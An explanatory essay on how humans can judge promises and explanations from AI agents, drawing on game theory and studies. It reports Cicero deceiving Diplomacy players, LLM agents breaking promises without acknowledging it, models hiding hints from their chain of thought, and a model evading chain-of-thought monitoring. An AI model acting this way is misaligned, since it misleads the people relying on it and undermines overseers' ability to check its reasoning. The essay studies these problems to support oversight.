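In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much cheap talk can convey when the speaker knows something the listener doesn't. Suppose the maintenance agent has surveyed the drains and knows how much the town should spend on clearing them. The right amount is equally likely to be any figure from £0 to £100,000. The treasurer wants to spend that amount, and the agent wants her to spend £10,000 more. For both, the loss grows with the square of the difference between the amount spent and the amount they want. In units of £100,000,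 the right amount lies between 0 and 1, and the agent's bias, b, is 0.1.

If the treasurer took exact figures at face value, the agent would add £10,000 to each. If she deducted £10,000, it would add £20,000. Vaguer messages can escape this problem. Suppose the agent reports only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at a. The treasurer then spends the average of the range she hears about, which is a/2 or (1 + a)/2. An agent whose survey falls exactly on the line must be indifferent between the two messages, so the amount it wants, a + b, must lie halfway between those averages:

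a + b = ½ [a/2 + (1 + a)/2], which gives a = ½ − 2b

With b at 0.1, the line is at 0.3. The treasurer spends £15,000 after "low" and £65,000 after "high", and the agent has no reason to lie. For example, if the survey shows £25,000, the agent wants £35,000, which is closer to £15,000 than to £65,000.

With more messages, each range has to be longer than the one below it by 4b. When b is 0.1, three ranges would need a total length of more than 1.2, so at most two messages can be informative. When b is 0.25 or more, even two ranges don't fit, and the treasurer learns nothing. Economists call this babbling. It can happen with a smaller bias too, because an agent has no reason to make its messages informative if the treasurer ignores them.

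The two messages reduce the treasurer's typical error from about £29,000 to £18,000. The agent would prefer her to know the exact figure. She would then always spend £10,000 less than it wants, but its average loss would be smaller than when she has to guess. The agent would therefore benefit from being able to commit itself to telling the truth.

According to *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026), people who interact only once tend to reveal more than this theory predicts for purely strategic speakers, and repeated interaction can make messages more informative as speakers build reputations.

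### When the bias is unknown

The treasurer could work out what "high" meant because she knew the agent's bias. If she wrongly assumes a bias of £10,000, she will still spend £65,000 after "high", but the message will not mean what she thinks it does.

| Agent's actual bias | It reports "high" when the survey exceeds | Average right amount after "high" | Treasurer's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
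| £0 | £40,000 | £70,000 | £5,000 too little |
| £10,000 | £30,000 | £65,000 | none |
| £20,000 | £20,000 | £60,000 | £5,000 too much |
| £40,000 or more | always | £50,000 | £15,000 too much |

No single discount is right for all these agents. She could eventually learn something about an agent's bias from its share of "high" reports, which rises from 60% in the top row to 100% in the bottom one. But with only ten annual reports, she can't reliably tell an agent that reports "high" 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time, and a run of bad winters could have the same effect as a larger bias.

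### Simple signals, and a label that undid them

Cheap talk can help people and machines cooperate when their interests partly overlap. In *Cooperating with machines* (2018), Crandall, Oudah and colleagues had people play repeated two-player games with each other and with a learning algorithm. Without messages, the algorithm did not reliably establish cooperation with people. The researchers then let it send short preset phrases that proposed a plan, threatened a penalty or commented on the last round. With these messages, it cooperated with people about as well as people did with each other.

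The algorithm's proposals came from the strategy it was following, so it usually did what it had proposed, whereas many people broke their word. Its partners could also check each proposal against its next few moves. A town that hears one promise a year has far fewer chances to check whether promises are kept.

In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested whether knowing that a partner is a machine changes this. In their prisoner's dilemma experiment, bots lost their advantage over people once players knew they were playing with bots. Players remained biased against a cooperative bot even after many rounds in which they could see its moves.

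Neither experiment used an LLM. Newer experiments in which people negotiate with LLM-based agents test related questions without repeating either design.

### How Cicero chose its moves and its words

Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, is the best-documented agent that made promises to people. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). In Diplomacy, seven players compete for supply centres on a map of Europe. They negotiate privately in pairs, then all move at the same time. One player's units can support another's attack, so rivals need each other's help, but nothing forces them to keep their promises.

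Moves can carry a message too. In a version of the game where players couldn't talk, another Meta agent entered one of Austria's home centres early on. An expert player explains in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that people often read this as an act of war.

Cicero combined a planning program with a language model that had learned from about 40,000 online games with messages. For each message, it went through these steps:

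1. The planner predicted every player's moves, weighing what people usually did after such a conversation against what would benefit that player.
2. It chose the best move for Cicero in response.
3. From the moves the other player was likely to make, it picked the one that would help Cicero most.
4. The language model wrote messages to match the two planned moves.
5. Filters discarded messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or would weaken Cicero's position.

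Cicero planned again whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played its latest plan. Suppose it planned to support England and offered England that support. If Germany then proposed a joint attack on England, Cicero might change its plan and accept. The offer to England matched Cicero's plan when Cicero sent it, but England would still lose territory.

The planner did give some weight to consistency. It chose the move a with the highest value of

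u(a) + λ log τ(a)

Here u(a) is how good the move is for Cicero, and τ(a) is the probability that a person would make it after the same conversation. Bakhtin and colleagues set λ at only 0.003. They used a larger value to predict other players' moves, so conversation affected those predictions more than it affected Cicero's own moves. The planner also did not account for how a broken promise might affect later turns. The moves Cicero discussed for future turns, including any it promised, came from a model that imitated people rather than from the planner.

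### Cicero's record with people

Cicero played 40 games in an online league in 2022, with five minutes for negotiation each turn. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. The researchers did not tell players which games included an AI. These scores show that Cicero could win against people, but they don't measure whether those people could rely on its messages.

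In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) studied 24 games of Diplomacy. Each game had two to four human players, who knew they would face a bot, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. The human players marked every message they sent as true, false or neutral, and every message they received as true or false.

Cicero won 20 games. It held 59% of the seats, so it would have won about 14 if every seat had an equal chance. Its strength seems to have come mainly from its moves. In separate games between copies of Cicero, being able to exchange messages added at most about 0.2 supply centres on average, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

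People suspected Cicero of lying in 14.4% of its messages to them, about twice the rate for messages from other people (7.1%). Yet a program that compared messages with moves found broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, compared with 1.5% of messages between people. Only about half of the cases the program flagged were real, so the program's rates are unreliable. The comparison between them holds only if the program made similar mistakes with both kinds of player.

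People were also poor at spotting each other's lies. They marked 45 of their messages to other people as lies, and the recipients suspected five. Suspecting 7.1% of messages at random would have caught about three.

People lied to Cicero more often than to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues put the rates at 3.7% and 0.6%, but they divide both counts of lies by all the messages people sent. As a share of the messages people sent to each kind of player, the rates are about 5.3% and 2.0%. The relative difference is then smaller but still substantial.

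### Did Cicero deceive?

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) argue that Cicero was "an expert liar". Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded it. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues point out that a change of plan can't explain the promise, because the agreement with Germany came first. In another game, Cicero broke down for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

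Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. An agent can meet this definition without having any beliefs of its own.

Cicero's developers claimed they had made it "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They had it write messages to match its planned moves, but admitted that some messages still contradicted its plans. In a small test, the filter meant to catch these contradictions found 65% of them. The promise to England could have been a message that the filter missed, without any part of Cicero planning a lie. The messages alone don't show whether this happened, because one would also need to know what Cicero was planning when it wrote to England. The story about the girlfriend served no move in the game and may have imitated how people chat.

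Another filter strengthens Park and colleagues' case, even without a planned lie. It estimated how each message would change the other players' moves and blocked messages that would hurt Cicero, such as a warning that it was about to attack. Mirsky and colleagues note that selective disclosure can change someone's decisions even if every disclosed fact is true. Cicero could therefore mislead people by leaving things out, even when everything it wrote matched its plan.

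Park and colleagues chose striking examples from transcripts, which show that Cicero could mislead people but not how often it did. The claim that Cicero was "largely honest" is about frequency, and the 2024 study gives it some support. Park and colleagues also quote a developer's stronger claim, that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab". That is hard to reconcile with a planner that could turn on an ally whenever it found a better move.

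### Promises by LLM-based agents

Unlike Cicero, newer agents can play Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had general-purpose LLMs play each other and tracked the promises four models made over eight games each. The table shows how often these models broke their promises.

| Model | Neutrality | Defence | Joint attack | Support for a unit |
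|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 19% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral Small | 23% | 29% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 25% | 34% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi K2 | 30% | 49% | 62% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models break the promises that would limit them most. But some apparent betrayals may have been mistakes, because failures to act counted as broken promises. An agent can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, whereas supporting another unit requires a correctly written order, and the models often got such orders wrong. Another LLM judged whether each promise had been kept, and its judgments were only moderately reliable.

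*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares how often people and LLM-based agents keep their agreements in a conquest game with private, non-binding deals. Forty people played 82 games in total, with one person against three agents in each. The researchers then ran matching games with only agents. People kept 65.4% of their agreements and the agents in the matching games kept 70.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept 77.7%, was significantly more reliable than people.

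Gemini 3.1 Pro also sent deceptive messages in 31.2% of its negotiations, judging by its written reasoning, compared with 20.2% for the agents overall. An agent can keep most of its agreements and still mislead its partners about other things, such as which regions it wants. The comparison also doesn't show how often agents keep their word to people, because the agents' figures come from games without human players. O'Neill and colleagues found that instructing agents to deceive when necessary raised their win rate from 22.2% to 32.7%, so principals have a reason to give that instruction.

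Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine LLMs in games played only once, with no penalty for breaking a promise. The models departed from their announced actions in 56.6% of scenarios. When they broke a promise, their written reasoning usually did not acknowledge it, so searching that reasoning for signs of betrayal would have missed many cases.

That figure overstates how often such agents would betray someone. The researchers assigned the announcements, so each model decided whether to keep a promise it had not chosen to make. They argue that a model would probably break its own promises too, but they did not test this. Some of the broken promises also harmed nobody. If two players both announce that they will do a job that needs only one, either can drop out without making the group worse off.

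An agent's instructions may also affect whether it keeps its word. The prompt in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) describes messages as tools for influencing behaviour and tells agents they may act differently from what they announce, so an agent that breaks its word is acting within its instructions.

### Penalties and records

Shi and colleagues measure the temptation to break a promise as the most a participant could gain by acting differently while everyone else keeps their word. A penalty works if it is larger than that gain. Suppose the landlord's agent has agreed to let the town dig up the yard in June, and a film company then offers £8,000 more for the same weeks. If the landlord loses a deposit of D when the town can prove a breach, and the town can prove it with probability q, breaking the agreement pays only if £8,000 is more than qD. When q is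 80%, a deposit of more than £10,000 removes the temptation.

The treasurer needs to know how good a rival offer might be to set the deposit, but not what the agent intends. But a deposit deters only an agent that takes the landlord's losses into account. If the agent was designed to maximise bookings, it may accept the film company's offer anyway. The town would then at least have the deposit as compensation.

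Penalizing broken promises depends on keeping records of them, which requires promises specific enough to check. "I'll start on the drains by 1 September" is easier to check than "I'll give the drains priority". *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) found that, in games between people, discussing particular moves was associated with larger gains in territory than any other tactic measured. The researchers' explanation is that such talk is hard to fake. But players with strong alliances also have more moves to discuss, so the talk may be a result of their success.

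Mirsky and colleagues recommend that an agent's software keep a list of its outstanding commitments, so that it coordinates with the others again after a failure. With this list, an agent that replans as often as Cicero did could compare each new plan with its earlier promises and warn people when they no longer match. England would still lose Cicero's support, but it could prepare. Other participants can't check the agent's plan themselves, so they would rely on the agent for the warning, and an agent that gains from surprise has a reason not to send it.

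### Reputation

Reputation makes a broken promise costly without a formal penalty. Suppose the town's goodwill is worth £2,000 a month to the landlord and he loses it for good if his agent breaks its word. If the relationship has a probability δ of surviving each month, the goodwill he stands to lose is worth

£2,000 × δ/(1 − δ)

This is £18,000 when δ is 0.9, which is more than the film company's £8,000, but only £6,000 when δ is 0.75. So if the landlord is about to sell his flats, his agent's good record is a poor predictor of what it will do next.

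A record of keeping small promises is weak evidence that an agent will keep a large one. An agent that keeps its word only when it gives up little by doing so will have the same record as a reliable agent until it faces a real temptation. The record may not describe the same agent if the supplier has replaced the model or registered it under a new name.

Mirsky and colleagues point to reputation systems that combine direct experience with reports from others. Such systems can work without information about why an agent broke a promise, but they require accurate reports. Cicero's opponents suspected it twice as often as they did people, although it seems to have broken fewer commitments. A score based on their impressions would have penalized the more reliable player. The committee would do better to count the promises the agent kept and broke.

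### Agreements that execute themselves

In a conditional agreement, each participant authorises an action that happens only if the others authorise theirs, and software or a neutral party carries out all the actions. Participants therefore don't have to predict whether the others will keep their word. For example, two stag hunters could sign an agreement that commits them to hunting the stag only if both sign, so neither risks hunting it alone, whatever the other intended.

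The choice of condition affects whether people still have a reason to hold back. The six households by the river need three contributions of £1,000 to pay for the flood wall. If the software refunds everyone when fewer than three contribute, nobody wastes money on a wall that never gets built, but a household that expects three others to pay still has a reason to hold back. If instead all six must sign and each pays £500, no household can leave the cost to the others. Signing costs nothing if anyone refuses, and if everyone signs, each household is on average £8,500 better off than without the wall.

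No household has to know what the others intend, but each now has a veto. One might refuse because it expects the other five to build the wall anyway after the agreement fails. The software must also be able to check the condition. It can confirm that £500 has arrived, but not that a contractor has made a reasonable effort. It will also carry out the agreement even if circumstances change unexpectedly.

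A party that can bind itself can also use that power to make threats. If the landlord's agent could irrevocably commit to refusing less than £59,000 for the use of the yard, the treasurer would know exactly what it would do. Her best choice would be to pay, because digging up the road would cost the town £60,000 more. If she committed first to paying no more than £31,000, the agent's best choice would be to accept. If both made these commitments at the same time, they would reach no deal.

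## Explanations and argument

The maintenance agent opposes repairing the school roof this year. When the head teacher asks why, it replies that the roof will last another three years. She hires a roofer, who says it will last one. If the agent opposed the repair because of its estimate, the new figure should settle the matter without a vote or a deal. If the agent really favours the bridge, it will come up with another reason to oppose the repair.

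An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the decision. The committee doesn't always need a faithful explanation, since a roofer can check how long the roof will last whatever the agent's motive for raising the point. But the committee also has to predict what the agent will do if it loses the argument and guess which facts it has left out, and for that it needs the agent's real reasons. Mirsky and colleagues warn that a fluent explanation can make people more willing to accept a recommendation even when the explanation doesn't identify what the recommendation is based on.

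### Hints that models use but don't mention

Some LLMs, called reasoning models, write out a chain of thought before they answer. It reads like a record of how the model reached its answer, and in 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested whether that record is accurate. They asked a model each multiple-choice question twice, first without a hint and then with a hint that pointed to a particular option. If the model switched to that option, the hint probably influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

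Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation was not necessarily complete. When further training increased a model's use of hints, the model mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. An LLM judge found that the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size. A different method, which searched for keywords and passed only unclear cases to three LLM judges, gave an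 overall rate of 82.6%.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, by single judge | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
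| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods differ most on the professor. The keyword search counted any mention of him, while the single judge assessed whether the answer depended on his opinion. A model can mention a professor and then present the answer as its own calculation. Similarly, an agent may disclose that its supplier has bid for the bridge work without saying whether the bid affected its advice.

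Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, but this doesn't show that the model had become more open since 2025, because Young used more explicit hints and different criteria, and the model itself may have changed. Some answers may also have changed by coincidence, in which case the hint had no influence for the model to report. This could matter most for the hint about an earlier conversation, with which only about 11% of answers changed.

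People often see only the final answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the chain of thought and the final answer separately for words connected with a hint in the prompt. Such words appeared only in the chain of thought in 55.4% of cases, in both places in 32.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. These rates are approximate, because words such as "source" can turn up for other reasons. The prompt also told the models to select one answer, so some may have left out the hint only because they explained little. Still, a committee that reads only an agent's recommendation could miss a great deal that is in its chain of thought.

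That advantage may be shrinking. OpenAI's September 2026 model card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in how well others can monitor the model's chain of thought, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Its successor was even better at evading monitoring in some tests, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Researchers can also test the stated reasons. Young describes earlier experiments that cut a model's chain of thought short or inserted mistakes into it to see whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on those steps. The treasurer could run a simpler test by giving the maintenance agent the same bids with the companies' names removed. If its recommendation changes, and keeps changing when she repeats the test, the names mattered, whatever reasons the agent gave.

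For some problems, a model can translate the question into a program, which then computes the answer. The program's steps are a faithful explanation of the calculation because they produced the result. This would work for ranking repairs by cost per year of use, but not for deciding whether children matter more than trade. Even for the repairs, someone would still have to check that the program answers the right question.

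### An AI with an equal vote

In 2023 it was already possible to give an AI a vote, but hard to build one that could discuss a decision competently. In *Competent but Rigid* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023), 20 English teachers in China worked in pairs with an AI called AESER to rank three student essays. All three members of each group read the essays separately, presented their rankings, discussed them for up to 15 minutes and voted. AESER's scores came from a neural network trained on graded essays, but a researcher secretly chose when it spoke and which of its prepared questions and answers it used.

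Nine of the ten groups adopted AESER's original ranking. In the tenth, the teachers suggested a change and AESER agreed. AESER may have had less influence than this suggests, because in seven of the ten groups one teacher had agreed with it from the start, so its ranking already had two votes out of three.

Seven of the eleven teachers who initially disagreed with AESER switched to its ranking. Those who had been outnumbered often said the other teacher had persuaded them. One began to doubt herself when she saw that AESER and her colleague had produced the same ranking. AESER's agreement with another teacher may therefore have changed minds more than its explanations did.

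Twelve teachers appreciated AESER's questions, which made them re-examine their own scores. But it couldn't build on what the teachers said. When two of them disagreed about whether an essay was off-topic and asked for its view, it could only list sentences from the essay. Eight of the 20 teachers supported giving AESER an equal vote, and five strongly opposed it. Others wanted its vote to count for less or wanted it to earn their trust first.

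An explanation can also correctly identify what affected one decision but mislead people about later ones. AESER's explanations quoted the sentences that had contributed most to a score. Some teachers concluded that it judged each sentence on its own, although its design allowed it to combine information from the whole essay. One worried that a weak student could fool it with a few memorised phrases.

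LLM-based agents can respond to objections that nobody prepared them for, but they may give in too easily. In *Collaborative Causal Sensemaking*, Jain and Khurana (2026) point out that training a model to please its users can lead it to adopt their beliefs against the evidence. They want agents to contest a person's view and help test the alternatives. In their example, a physics student draws correct diagrams but explains them wrongly. Her teacher thinks she needs more practice, but the agent suggests that the student may have misunderstood the vocabulary, and the teacher and agent check. Jain and Khurana propose this as a research agenda and report no experiment.

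In experiments by Ko and colleagues, which involved only agents, a misleading majority often persuaded an agent to abandon a correct answer. A change of position is therefore weak evidence that an agent has understood an argument. A committee could learn more by also giving the agent a bad argument and checking whether it changes its position just as readily.

### Correcting one missing fact

Sometimes an agent's plan looks foolish because a person doesn't know something the agent knows. Model reconciliation, a method from research on automated planning, looks for the smallest correction to the person's picture of the task that makes the plan look sensible. Here a model means a description of the task: the possible actions, what each requires, what each costs and what the plan has to achieve. If the agent's plan π is the best one under its own model, the method searches for

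the smallest set of corrections E, taken from the agent's model, for which π is also the best plan under (the person's model + E)

Suppose the town has decided to repair both the bridge, which will take eight weeks, and the drains, which will take six. The treasurer believes that running the site costs £5,000 a week. The agent proposes doing one job after the other, which would take 14 weeks and cost £70,000 by her figures. Doing both at once would take eight weeks and cost £40,000, so the agent's plan seems to her to waste £30,000.

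Her picture differs from the agent's in two ways. She doesn't know that the lorries carrying the drainpipes have to cross the bridge, and she has the wrong weekly cost for the site, which is really £6,000. If the agent corrects only the weekly cost, its plan looks even worse, at £84,000 against £48,000. If it tells her only about the lorries, she sees that the two jobs can't overlap and that its plan is as cheap as any that would work. The smallest correction is therefore to tell her that the lorries need the bridge.

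This explanation answers her objection but leaves her £14,000 short, because she still expects the work to cost £70,000. A correction can be true, relevant and minimal but leave other mistakes uncorrected, so the agent should also check whether she is about to use its plan for something else, such as setting a budget.

To choose the right correction, the agent has to know what she believes. If it wrongly assumes that she knows about the lorries, it may explain the weekly cost and leave her more puzzled. The search also gets harder as the number of differences grows, because 20 differences allow more than a million possible sets of corrections.

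The basic method assumes the agent's model is correct, but the treasurer may know of another road the lorries could use. In that case the agent should correct its model and plan again. Mirsky and colleagues favour explanations that people can question and revise, which would let people and agents correct each other.

### Which claims stand

When several people and agents raise objections, the committee has to keep track of which ones have been answered. An argumentation framework does this with a list of claims and a record of which claims attack which. A rule then determines which claims to accept. One cautious rule accepts every claim that nothing attacks, rejects every claim that an accepted claim attacks, and repeats both steps with the remaining claims until nothing changes.

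Suppose the committee is discussing the bridge:

- **A:** The survey shows that the bridge won't carry lorries for another year, so it should come first.
- **B:** The survey used the wrong thickness for the steel, so nobody can rely on it.
- **C:** The surveyor measured the steel again in May and got the same thickness.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so C stands and defeats B. This leaves A with no surviving attacker, so A stands too. If the shopkeeper then shows that the May measurements covered a different bridge, her claim defeats C, so B stands and defeats A.

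The result depends on how the claims relate to each other, not on how many participants repeat them. Four agents that mistakenly believe B add no more support for it than one would. People can also see which claim they would have to defeat to change the conclusion. Mirsky and colleagues point out that a majority vote or an LLM judge, by contrast, can produce an answer without showing what evidence supports it.

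Somebody still has to turn the discussion into claims and attacks. An LLM could do this from the minutes, but it might miss the shopkeeper's remark or record it as support for the survey. The example with A, B and C has three claims and two attacks. If the LLM has an independent 90% chance of recording each item correctly, it has only a 59% chance of getting the whole record right. With 20 items, that chance falls to 12%. Not every error would change the result, but the rule can't detect the ones that do. Mirsky and colleagues therefore recommend linking each claim to its evidence and letting people correct the record.

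Both methods also assume that the agent reports the reasons it actually uses. In the lorry example, the agent might prefer the longer job because its supplier charges by the week. The lorries do need the bridge, so its explanation would be true but not faithful to its reasoning. The treasurer could test the explanation by telling the agent that another road is available. If the agent still recommends doing one job at a time and gives a new reason, the lorries probably weren't the basis for its recommendation.

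An argumentation framework has the same limitation. The agent may present only the claims that favour the bridge, and each may survive every attack. The claims are still useful because others can check them. But refuting one won't necessarily change the agent's vote, and the record won't include facts that nobody mentioned.

### Understanding a decision and accepting it

The head teacher may understand exactly why the roof lost and still think the decision was unfair. She may also accept it without following the reasoning, because she trusts the committee. Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for cases where people accept a decision as legitimate even though they wanted a different outcome.

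In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested whether hearing from others strengthens this consent. They recruited 181 people in the United States to vote on three proposals: a $30 minimum wage, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong preference for domestic applicants. Each participant then saw a simulated result that went against their view.

Fulay and colleagues randomly assigned about half of the participants to first give a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI about their lives and opinions. In a separate random assignment, about half saw a chart that placed people who had given interviews by how strongly an LLM predicted they would support the proposal. They looked at three or more people with different views, listened to recordings from the interviews and guessed how each person would vote. The participants who did not see the chart went straight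 from voting to the result and a brief justification.

The table shows how the chart affected people who hadn't given an interview. A standard deviation measures how widely the participants' answers typically varied.

| Measure | Change, in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of how the group decided | +0.77 | below 0.001 |
| Trust in the outcome | +0.71 | below 0.001 |
| Willingness to abide by it | +0.34 | 0.06 |
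| Feeling that their own input mattered | +0.29 | 0.06 |
| Support for the policies themselves | +0.10 | 0.32 |

People understood and trusted the process more without clearly changing their minds about the policies. The evidence that they became more willing to comply is weaker. They also viewed others as more rational and worthy of respect, but didn't become significantly more willing to engage with them.

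The interview made people feel more heard (+0.51) but did not significantly increase their trust. It also seems to have weakened the chart's effect. Among people who were interviewed, seeing the chart raised trust by only an estimated 0.18 or so. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people had invested more in the process and so reacted more strongly to losing. A landlord whose agent interviews him at length about the drains may also find it harder to accept a vote against them.

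The researchers had fixed every result in advance, and they chose the people shown on the chart so that average support matched it. People's trust therefore grew even though no vote had produced the decision. A supplier could use the same techniques to win acceptance for a bad decision, so the committee can't treat trust as evidence that its process is sound.

The experiment doesn't show which part of the chart helped, or whether a good written explanation would have worked as well. The decision was also simulated, so participants gave up nothing by abiding by it. Although AI conducted the interviews and predicted people's views, no agent voted. People might react differently if an agent cast the deciding vote against them.

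In follow-up interviews, one participant wanted "a sentence or two about why it didn't pass". Another dismissed majority support as an explanation, saying, "That's not a reason." Some wanted to revise the proposals or vote again, and one said she had to respect the outcome but could still protest and write letters.

A right to contest a decision would give the head teacher somewhere to send such a letter. To use that right, she needs to be given reasons specific enough to dispute, and a reviewer with the power to change the result. If the maintenance agent reviews challenges to its own advice, it may repeat its original mistake. The reviewer should therefore check the evidence, such as the roofer's report, and not only the agent's summary.

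Challenges also take time. If each challenge stops work for a month and unspent money goes back to the county at the end of March, the landlord's agent could use three weak objections to block a decision made in January. The committee could limit such delays by pausing the work only when a challenge, if correct, would defeat a claim that the decision depends on. In the bridge example, the committee would pause the work for evidence that the May measurements were wrong, but not for a complaint about the colour of the new railings.

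### When the disagreement is about values

Suppose everyone agrees on the facts, and the town can afford the drains and one other repair. The head teacher wants the roof because children need a dry school, and the shopkeeper wants the bridge because traders need customers. Their claims attack each other, so the cautious rule accepts neither. Some argumentation frameworks also include the value behind each claim, and an attack fails if the listener ranks the attacked claim's value above the attacking claim's. A listener who puts children first would then accept the claim for the roof, and one who puts trade first would accept the claim for the bridge.

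This shows what the dispute is about and what could still settle it. If the water in the classroom turns out to come from a broken radiator, the argument for the roof no longer holds for anyone, whether they put children or trade first.

Mirsky and colleagues recommend keeping such disagreements visible. A record of them shows whose priorities prevailed and helps with later decisions. If the minutes record only that the committee agreed on the bridge, an agent that learns from them may misjudge what the head teacher wants. If they also record her objection, the committee can give her priorities more weight next year, or at least notice if she loses every time.

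The first reason to resolve the disagreement is that the committee loses the money if it is still deliberating at the end of March. Listening to each other also doesn't always bring people closer. In Fulay and colleagues' study, hearing opposing views sometimes made participants more aware of their divisions, and one feared that further conversation would not end well. Visible differences can also weaken the town's bargaining position if the landlord's agent infers from them how badly members want the drains repaired.

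The committee can make a decision without resolving the disagreement. It could vote for the bridge by three to two, start work, record the head teacher's reasons and set a date to reconsider the roof. This works for the repair budget because the roof can still come next. It would work less well if the town were selling the school, since no later vote could give the losing side what it wanted. In that case, the committee would have more reason to spend time looking for an option that both sides can accept.

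An agent can also protect its position by presenting a factual dispute as a difference in values. If the maintenance agent says that it gives more weight to safety, nobody can refute that by inspecting the bridge. The treasurer can ask which inspection result would change the agent's recommendation, write down the answer and then order the inspection. If the inspection produces that result and the agent still recommends the bridge, safety was not the whole explanation.
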